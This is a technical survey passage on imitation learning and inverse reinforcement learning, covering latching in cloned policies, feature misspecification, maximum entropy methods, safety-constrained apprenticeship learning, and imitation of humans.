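A learner trained only on recordings treats its history as if the expert had produced it. The expert would pull lever 1 with probability 0.9 if it were correct and 0.025 if another lever were. Multiplying these by the probability of the minus in each case gives lever 1 a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and each other lever a weight of 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.0175. The learner gives lever 1 a 79 percent probability of being correct, and so probably pulls it again. Every further pull of lever 1 multiplies its odds against any other lever by at least 15, even if every result is a minus. This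 behaviour, called latching, matches reports of cloned driving policies that repeat their last steering or braking command.

A learner that knows it chose lever 1 at random updates only on the minus. This gives weights of 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.7 for each of the others, so the probability that lever 1 is correct drops to 10 percent. Practising in the environment teaches a learner this distinction, because it sees the results of its own choices.

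In simulations of 2,000 steps, the on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched it in some settings and latched in others, and small changes in the noise were enough to switch it between the two. When it latched, it pulled the right lever in about a fifth of the runs, no better than chance.

Swamy and colleagues then prove a general version for very long tasks, assuming that the history eventually contains enough information about the context. Let ε(t) be the moment error at step t. The average gap per step is at most the long-run value of ε(t) for reward moments and H times that value for on-Q moments. For off-Q moments, the bound is the sum of all the errors from the beginning, so early mistakes may have a lasting effect.

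The cliff example shows why. Suppose the learner steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error tends to zero, but it has only a 1 percent chance of still being at the top after 99 steps, and it eventually falls with probability 1. The paper's proof leaves out the chance that the learner has already fallen, so it gives an average gap that grows without limit. The gap actually approaches the expert's full advantage at each step, so the conclusion about early mistakes still holds.

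They also hid the target speed from the cheetah and, for the first 200 steps, from the ant. Giving a clone the last five steps of history made it worse on both tasks. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better. DAgger also received expert answers for 180 to 225 additional runs, so the fairest comparison is between each method with and without history.

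### What the learner has to be able to represent

The three expansions need different function classes, and recent work has asked which of these a learner can manage with. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, study off-Q moments under the assumption that the action values of every policy are linear in k known features. Their algorithm, SPOIL, optimises the same objective as AdVIL. In each round it computes

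g = average over recorded pairs of ( φ(s,a) − φ(s,π) ),

which is the gap in features between the expert's actions and the learner's in the expert's states. It sets the weights in the direction of g, as the projection algorithm would, and then makes actions with a high weighted feature total more likely. It needs neither a model nor a simulator, and the designer doesn't have to specify a class of policies that contains the expert's.

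The number of demonstrations grows as k/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), compared with k/((1 − γ)²ε²) for the projection algorithm. The first is a hundred times larger when γ = 0.9. This ratio corresponds to the factor T² for off-Q moments, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T. The assumption is also much stronger than assuming a linear reward, because it restricts the dynamics too.

Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL on an artificial problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. It did well whether the expert followed a simple linear rule or a neural network, but cloning did much worse with the neural network. They point out that the environment was much simpler than the expert's policy, and that cloning should do better when the policy is the simpler of the two. On three standard control tasks, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn, which optimises nearly the same objective.

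In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) develop the on-Q case and ask whether the learner can do well with a number of samples that depends on the size of its function class, not the number of states. The answer depends on what the class contains and whether the learner can query the expert.

| The class contains | Recordings only | Interaction and queries |
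|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The expert's action values | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The result in the top row does not apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, because they are given the transition probabilities. The proof uses two-step tasks in which the learner is given only the exact reward. The reward determines which second states are good, but the learner still has to find out which actions lead to them, separately for each starting state.

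The middle row shows that querying the expert makes a real difference for on-Q moments. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one step at a time, starting from the first. At each step it runs the policy learned so far and asks the expert for its actions in the states reached. Then it alternates between finding the f under which the learner trails the expert most and making actions with high values of f more likely. Because the earlier steps are already fixed, the distribution of states doesn't change while OVI solves the game.

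In the worst case, the method needs on the order of T⁵R⁴/ε⁴ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where R is the largest possible total reward. With T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is a billion queries. A variant reduces the number to T³R²/ε², or 100,000 in this example, but needs as many runs in the environment as the original method.

In their experiments, the expert was a neural network with 64 units in each layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Each method got ten recordings or ten rounds of queries on four simple control tasks. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but worse with fewer, while a simplified version of OVI still did well with the smallest network. On a separate artificial problem, OVI approached the expert's reward faster than DAgger, although its runs became no more like the expert's. The learner had matched the expert's value without copying its behaviour,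 as Abbeel and Ng set out to do in 2004.

A learner may also be unable to match the expert's value, for example if it can't balance as well as the expert on a narrow path. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that start the learner from the expert's states, like those in the previous section. It proves that it helps to also practise in states reached by good policies that the learner can carry out.

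### Moments in language models

The same choice of moments arises for a language model that writes one word at a time. *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) applies both kinds of action-value moment to distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". It trains the student adversarially against two learned value functions, one for the states in a fixed dataset and one for the states that the student's own text leads to.

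Distillation is now common for agents that act over many steps, and its failures are usually attributed to compounding error, in which the student drifts into situations where the teacher's guidance is unreliable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests this explanation by letting the teacher take over late in the student's runs, in the states where the two models disagreed most. The teacher could still finish the task from there, and it did better than the student in every environment. So the student's mistakes were often recoverable, and drift alone can't account for the failures. In these methods the teacher only scores each word the student produces. An on-Q moment would weight each choice by its effect on the final outcome, which a word-by-word score may miss.

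## What the choice of features decides

The designer chooses the features before the learner sees any demonstrations. If the list omits something the true reward depends on, or records it on a scale that hides it, the 2004 algorithms can still stop with feature expectations that exactly match the expert's. The harm depends on what is missing and on whether the learner tries to match the expert or to beat it.

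### Rewards that are only nearly linear

Suppose the true reward is

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + e(s,a),

where e is the part that the features can't express. Abbeel and Ng noted that the learner then falls short of the expert by at most an extra amount of the order of the largest |e|. The constant is easy to work out. A policy's discounted visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), so e changes its value by at most max|e|/(1 − γ). At worst, e raises the expert's value by this much and lowers the learner's by the same amount, which makes 2·max|e|/(1 − γ) in total.

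Syed and Schapire include the same term in MWAL's guarantee. They define the representation error as

ε_R = min over w of [ max over s of |R(s) − w·φ(s)| ],

the largest gap that remains under the best allowed weights. The total error in the guarantee can't be smaller than 2ε_R/(1 − γ), however many demonstrations and iterations the learner uses. With γ = 0.9 and ε_R = 0.05, this floor is 1, or a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

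A learner that behaves much like the expert loses less than this. The exact extra gap is

Σ ( x_E(s,a) − x(s,a) ) e(s,a), summed over all state-action pairs,

where x_E and x are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. An error in the reward therefore matters only at pairs that one of them visits more than the other.

The bound doesn't help a designer judge a list of features, because calculating ε_R requires the true reward. ε_R also depends on the state where the features fit the reward worst, so one state with an unusual reward can make the bound useless even if neither the expert nor the learner ever visits it.

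### A missing feature

In the three-action example, suppose that action C has a value of 1 on a third feature that the designer forgot to list, and that the true weights are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The reward per step is then 0.25 for A or B and 0.5 for C. The learner still has access to only the first two features.

| Policy | Discounted visits to A, B and C | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at (5,3) | 5, 3, 2 | 3.0 |
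| Exact match | 5, 3, 2 | 3.0 |
| MWAL's policy at (6,4) | 6, 4, 0 | 2.5 |

With a complete feature list, the policy at (6,4) was certain to beat the expert by 1, but with the incomplete list it trails by 0.5. The representation error is 0.5 because C has a value of zero on every listed feature, so no weights can give it a reward. The bound allows a loss of 10, twice the most any policy can earn here.

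Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the value of every policy equally, so it never changes which policy is better. The true reward is 0.5 for C and 0.25 for A and B, which equals a constant of 0.5 plus a weight of −0.25 on each of the two listed features. Leaving C off the list therefore reversed the signs of their weights. The designer was right that the two features are good, but each step spent collecting them is unavailable for C, which has a higher reward. A learner that matches the expert is safe whatever the signs are, but MWAL relied on the signs and so spent no steps on C.

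Outperforming the expert therefore requires a complete list of features with the correct signs. A designer who doubts the list can include the negative of every feature, which turns MWAL back into an algorithm that matches the expert's feature expectations.

Matching isn't always safe either. It worked here because the visits to A, B and C sum to 10, so two feature totals determine all three visit counts. If we add an action D that earns nothing but has the same listed features as C, a learner can match (5,3) exactly by playing D wherever the expert plays C. The learner's policy then has a value of 2.0, lower than that of the policy at (6,4). The expert's behaviour contains information about the forgotten feature, but a matching learner uses that information only to the extent that the listed features determine the learner's actions.

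### The scale of the features

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper that dates from 2007, argued that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the designer knows the true scale of each feature. Their example has two features with equal weights. The learner matches the expert on the second feature and trails by ε on the first, where the expert's total is zero. (As printed, the example sets the learner's second total to zero, but their formula needs it to equal the expert's.) If the true reward multiplies the features by λ₁ and λ₂, the learner's value as a fraction of the expert's is

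1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/μ_E,2,

which falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because multiplying a feature by λ₁ in the reward is the same as multiplying its weight, so a large λ₁ violates Abbeel and Ng's limit on the weights. Neu and Szepesvári also ask for a limit on the ratio of the two values, whereas the theorem limits the difference.

The objection does show that the assumption on the weights matters more than it seems. Any reward can be scaled down until its weights sum to 1, but this also scales down the losses. Suppose the designer of the three-action example records the second feature in units a hundred times larger, so that B has features (0, 0.01) and the expert's totals are (5, 0.03). If the true weights were (0.5, 0.5) in the old units, they are (0.5, 50) in the new ones. Starting from always-C, the projection algorithm adds always-A and moves to (5,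 0). If ε = 0.1, it stops there, because it is only 0.03 from the expert. The result never plays B and has a value of 2.5, compared with the expert's 4.

The guarantee still holds, because scaling the weights down to sum to 1 turns the loss of 1.5 into 0.03. To keep the loss below 0.1 in the original units, ε would have to be about 0.002. The designer would need to know the true weights to work this out. Rescaling each feature so that its largest value is 1 would help here, but not with a feature such as collisions, which may really be worth a hundred times as much as the others.

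Neu and Szepesvári's alternative combines cloning with inverse reinforcement learning. It measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the expert's, in the states that the expert visits:

J = Σ μ̂(s) ( π(a|s) − π̂_E(a|s) )², summed over all state-action pairs,

where μ̂(s) is the share of time that the expert spent in s and π̂_E is how often it took each action there. A cloning method would adjust the policy directly. Neu and Szepesvári adjust the reward weights instead, solve the MDP for these weights, and give each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q is its optimal value and β sets how strongly the policy prefers the best action. Unlike a clone, the learner then has some guidance in states that the expert never visited.

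To improve the weights, the method uses the derivative of Q with respect to each weight. Neu and Szepesvári prove that, for almost all values of the weights, this derivative is the expected discounted total of the corresponding feature under the optimal policy. These derivatives are the successor features that later model-free methods learn from recordings.

Ordinary gradient descent on the weights would still depend on the scale of the features. Neu and Szepesvári use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. With very small steps, the sequence of policies is then the same however the designer scales or combines the features.

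They tested this on grids of 10 by 10 cells with five random features, using ten demonstrations of 100 steps. The table gives the average error J. For the second row, they multiplied the features by a random matrix, which leaves the true reward linear in the new features. For the third, they added random noise of up to half each feature's largest value.

| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | Max-margin |
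|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Noisy | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The natural gradient was the most robust of the three, and a plain gradient with adaptive step sizes came close to it. The comparison with max-margin is less fair, because J measures how well the learner copies the expert's actions, which max-margin isn't designed to do. But Neu and Szepesvári scored max-margin by the best policy from its first 100 iterations, which favors it.

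Their other test was a sailing problem on a 4 by 4 lake, where the true weight on sailing into the wind was −100,000 and the other five weights were between −1 and −4. When the weights are scaled so that their sizes sum to 1, none of those five exceeds 0.00004. A match of any practical accuracy therefore guarantees that the boat won't sail into the wind much, but almost nothing about the other penalties. The natural gradient chose the expert's action in clearly more states than max-margin did.

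### Choosing among policies that match

Suppose the only feature is the car's lane position, which is 0 in the left lane, ½ in the middle and 1 in the right. With γ = 0.9, an expert who always keeps to the middle has a feature total of 5. A learner that spends half its trips in the left lane and half in the right also averages 5, so it matches the expert without ever driving in the middle.

The projection algorithm finds this mixture if it starts from always-left. The first weight rewards positions further right, so the solver returns always-right, and the feature expectations of the two policies average 5. The algorithm could hardly find anything else, since keeping to the middle is never the best response to a nonzero weight on lane position. If the true reward is 1 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere, the expert earns 10 and the learner earns nothing. Even with a constant term allowed,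 the closest linear reward is the constant ½, which is off by ½ in every lane, so the error bound is 2 · ½ / 0.1 = 10, exactly the learner's loss.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among the policies that match. It picks the one with the most random behaviour, measured by the entropy −Σ p log p over all possible runs. The aim is to match the expert's totals and assume nothing else. When the environment is deterministic, each run then has a probability proportional to exp(w · its feature totals), and only one distribution of this form matches. The learner finds w by repeatedly adding a small multiple of μ_E − μ(π), the same difference that the projection algorithm uses as its weights. Every policy that matches has the usual worst-case guarantee, so choosing the most random one does not weaken it.

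Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to drivers' choice of routes. A model that gives every route some probability suits this data because drivers are inconsistent. It can also predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

When the environment is random, maximising the entropy of whole runs has the unwanted effect of favouring actions with unpredictable outcomes. Suppose two actions have the same features, but one always leads to the same state and the other leads to one of ten states at random. The learner takes the random action 10 times out of 11, because the environment's randomness counts towards the entropy. *Maximum causal entropy* counts only the randomness of the actions, given what has happened so far, so the learner takes each action half of the time. Osa and colleagues explain that this stops the learner from seeking out unpredictable parts of the environment.

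This rule also determines which of the two ways of matching the expert at (5,3) the learner uses. Over ten steps, randomising at every step has ten times the causal entropy of drawing one action at the start and repeating it, so the learner gets the expert's own policy. The weights are about (0.92, 0.41), which make A 2.5 times and B 1.5 times as likely as C. No nonzero linear reward makes this expert optimal, but the entropy method can explain the expert's behaviour with a sensible reward because its model allows the expert to choose worse actions sometimes.

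The most random policy that matches the expert's feature expectations is not necessarily a good one. In the lane example, if the car can move to any lane at each step, this policy has a weight of zero and picks its lane at random. It spends a third of its time in the middle lane, earns 3.3 of the expert's 10, and changes lanes often. Maximizing entropy determines which matching policy the learner returns, but the learner needs a better feature, such as one that is 1 in the middle lane, to identify what the expert was doing.

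### Safety constraints

Matching a total averaged over runs also does little to limit rare and dangerous events. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, give an example on an 8-by-8 grid with some unsafe cells. The agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one, and 20 percent of its moves are random. The four features measure how close it is to the two cells with the highest rewards and the two with the lowest. An expert that is optimal for the true reward enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps on 24.6 percent of its runs. The policy learned from 10,000 demonstrations, all of them safe, entered one with a probability of 82.6 percent.

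About 2,500 of 10,000 random runs by this expert would have been unsafe, so the demonstrations must have been selected. Zhou and Li consider this realistic, because people mostly demonstrate successes and failing on purpose can wreck the machine. The learned reward was high around the goal and almost the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours.

A designer who knows which cells are unsafe could include a feature that is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. The feature's total in these demonstrations is zero, so a learner that matches it to within ε makes at most ε discounted visits to unsafe cells. With γ = 0.99, a visit in the first 64 steps counts for at least 0.53, so the probability of entering an unsafe cell in that time is at most ε/0.53, or 19 percent for ε = 0.1, if any policy can match so closely. Zhou and Li allowed a distance of 10 in their experiments, which would not limit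 this probability.

In the CEGAL algorithm, the safety limit is a separate rule, such as "enter an unsafe cell within 64 steps on at most 20 percent of runs". A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of such events exactly from the transition probabilities, tests every policy.

1. Start with any policy that satisfies the rule, such as staying in the first cell.
2. Choose reward weights, find the best response and check it against the rule.
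3. If it passes, add it to the set of safe policies. If it fails, find a smallest set of unsafe runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit, and store the feature totals of this counterexample.
4. Choose the next weights to separate the expert from the safe policies, as in max-margin, and also to separate the safe policies from the counterexamples. After a failure, give the second aim more weight. After a success, return to imitating the expert alone.
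5. Stop when a safe policy is within ε of the expert, or when giving more weight to safety no longer helps. In the second case, return the safe policy closest to the expert.

The resulting policy always satisfies the rule and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. This guarantees little about performance, since the algorithm may return the starting policy. It did much better on the grid, where the policies learned under limits of 20 and 5 percent entered unsafe cells with probabilities of 19.0 and 4.2 percent, both lower than the expert's.

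Zhou and Li also tried two standard control problems. In one, a cart has to keep a pole upright for 200 steps without letting it tilt too far while the cart is off-centre. In the other, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill within 66 steps, with speed limits near the edges. Each learner received 2,000 safe demonstrations.

| Method | Cart: chance of violation | Steps upright | Car: chance of violation | Steps to the top |
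|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never |
| Safest policy | 0% | 8 | 0% | never |

Safety conflicts with performance here, since the safest cart policy lets the pole fall straight away and the safest car policy stays at the bottom of the hill. The violation figures come from models that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the rule holds in the real system only if the model is accurate. Matching alone also failed to get within the permitted distance of the expert on the car problem, even after 50 iterations, so some of its violations there may come from a poor match.

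Failed demonstrations can also show a learner what to avoid. Osa and colleagues describe an entropy method that matches the features of successful runs while moving away from those of failed ones. Zhou and Li object that the method needs many failures, which can be expensive to collect.

### Imitating a person

On Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the 2004 max-margin algorithm as a contest between a classifier and an imitator. He compares it with his own proposal, which is to train an agent until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from a person's. He finds the two nearly identical, apart from two simplifying assumptions in Abbeel and Ng's work. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, so a linear classifier is enough, and that the agent can do everything the person can, so a match always exists.

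Christiano gives an example of what goes wrong without the second assumption. In a video game, the person sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. The classifier may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An agent trained on this rule chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the person.

How badly this affects the 2004 algorithms depends on the game. If no policy ever collects a star, the star total is zero for all of them, and the mixture nearest to the person can still match the score exactly, though a single policy trained on the final weights is not guaranteed to. The mixture also does worse if the agent can get stars by neglecting everything else. Suppose the person has a score of 10 and collects 10 stars, and the agent can either score 10 with no stars or get 9 stars and score nothing. The nearest mixture does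 each about half of the time, so its average score is about 5. If only the score matters, that is about half as good as always ignoring the stars.

Christiano suggests that after inspecting the classifier, the person should stop collecting stars, keep playing as well as possible, and train the classifier again. He expects this to be harder when the person and the agent move through the game in quite different ways, and suggests that an AI assistant could help the person play in a style the agent can copy.

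Christiano concludes that the 2004 method is imitation, even though it uses reinforcement learning. It will copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration, and the feature list determines which quirks those are. Many people who worked on AI safety had ignored such methods because an imitator seems unable to surpass humans. Christiano disagrees, since the people giving the demonstrations can use AI systems themselves, but he calls it an open question how far this goes. He thinks the main problem is that imitating someone is often harder in practice than achieving the same goal another way.

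### Constructed and learned features

Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by calling for methods that find the features automatically. One reason to want such methods is that a reward can depend on a combination of listed features. Suppose police are nearby half of the time, and a driver goes fast only when they are not. The reward is 1 for each fast step without police, −1 for each fast step near police and 0 for each slow step. The designer lists "fast" and "police nearby" as separate features. With γ = 0.9, the driver's expected discounted total is 5 for each feature, and its value is 5. A learner that goes fast only when police are nearby has the same totals but a value of −5. Adding a third feature for "fast and police nearby" distinguishes the driver from the learner, because its total is 0 for the driver and 5 for the learner.

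Listing every combination of features in advance is impractical. Each of 20 yes-or-no features can appear in a combination as true, as false or not at all, which makes about 3.5 billion combinations. The learner would have to compute a total for each one, and matching them all would mean copying nearly everything the expert does. The number of demonstrations isn't an obstacle, because for the accuracy used in the section on demonstrations, the bound rises only from 1,570 recordings for 64 features to about 5,100 for all these combinations.

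Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) instead use the demonstrations to build combinations of features. Their algorithm, FIRL, starts from a large set of component features, many of them irrelevant, and forms logical combinations of those that matter for the expert's behaviour. It returns these combinations together with a reward. They tested it on a simulated highway with a "lawful" driver, who doesn't speed in the right lane, and an "outlaw", who speeds except near police cars. The table gives their results for the lawful driver. Maximum margin planning (MMP) learns a linear reward, and MMPBoost adds features to it by training classifiers.

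| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance in feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did barely better than random driving on the distance it is designed to reduce. Its guarantee covers the mixture of policies, and Levine and colleagues don't explain on the results page how they chose a policy to score, so the figure may reflect that choice more than the method. Summary figures can also make a method look better than it is. MMPBoost drove at exactly the expert's average speed, but the videos show it speeding in the right lane at times, and in the outlaw version it often sped near police cars.

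Other methods don't assume a linear reward. Osa and colleagues describe early methods that build the reward by boosting, which adds up many simple learned functions, and that were used for walking robots and off-road driving. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) learns a smooth nonlinear function of the features and estimates how relevant each feature is. The designer still has to choose the inputs, and Osa and colleagues warn that this choice strongly affects whether the method can represent the true reward.

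Neural networks can learn the reward from raw data. In guided cost learning, a 2016 method that Osa and colleagues describe, a network assigns a cost to each run. The learner runs its current policy, adjusts the network so that the demonstrations cost less than the sampled runs, improves the policy under the new cost and repeats. It uses the maximum entropy rule to choose among the many costs that fit. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that methods of this family have learned rewards from pixels in gridworlds and scaled to simulated robots that move continuously.

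Feature matching now also uses learned features, as in the successor feature matching of Jain and colleagues. Features trained to predict the next state worked best there, but the reward doesn't have to be linear in such features. In the lane example, lane position and steering action perfectly predict the next lane position, yet a learner that matches the expert on lane position can still spend every trip in the wrong lane.
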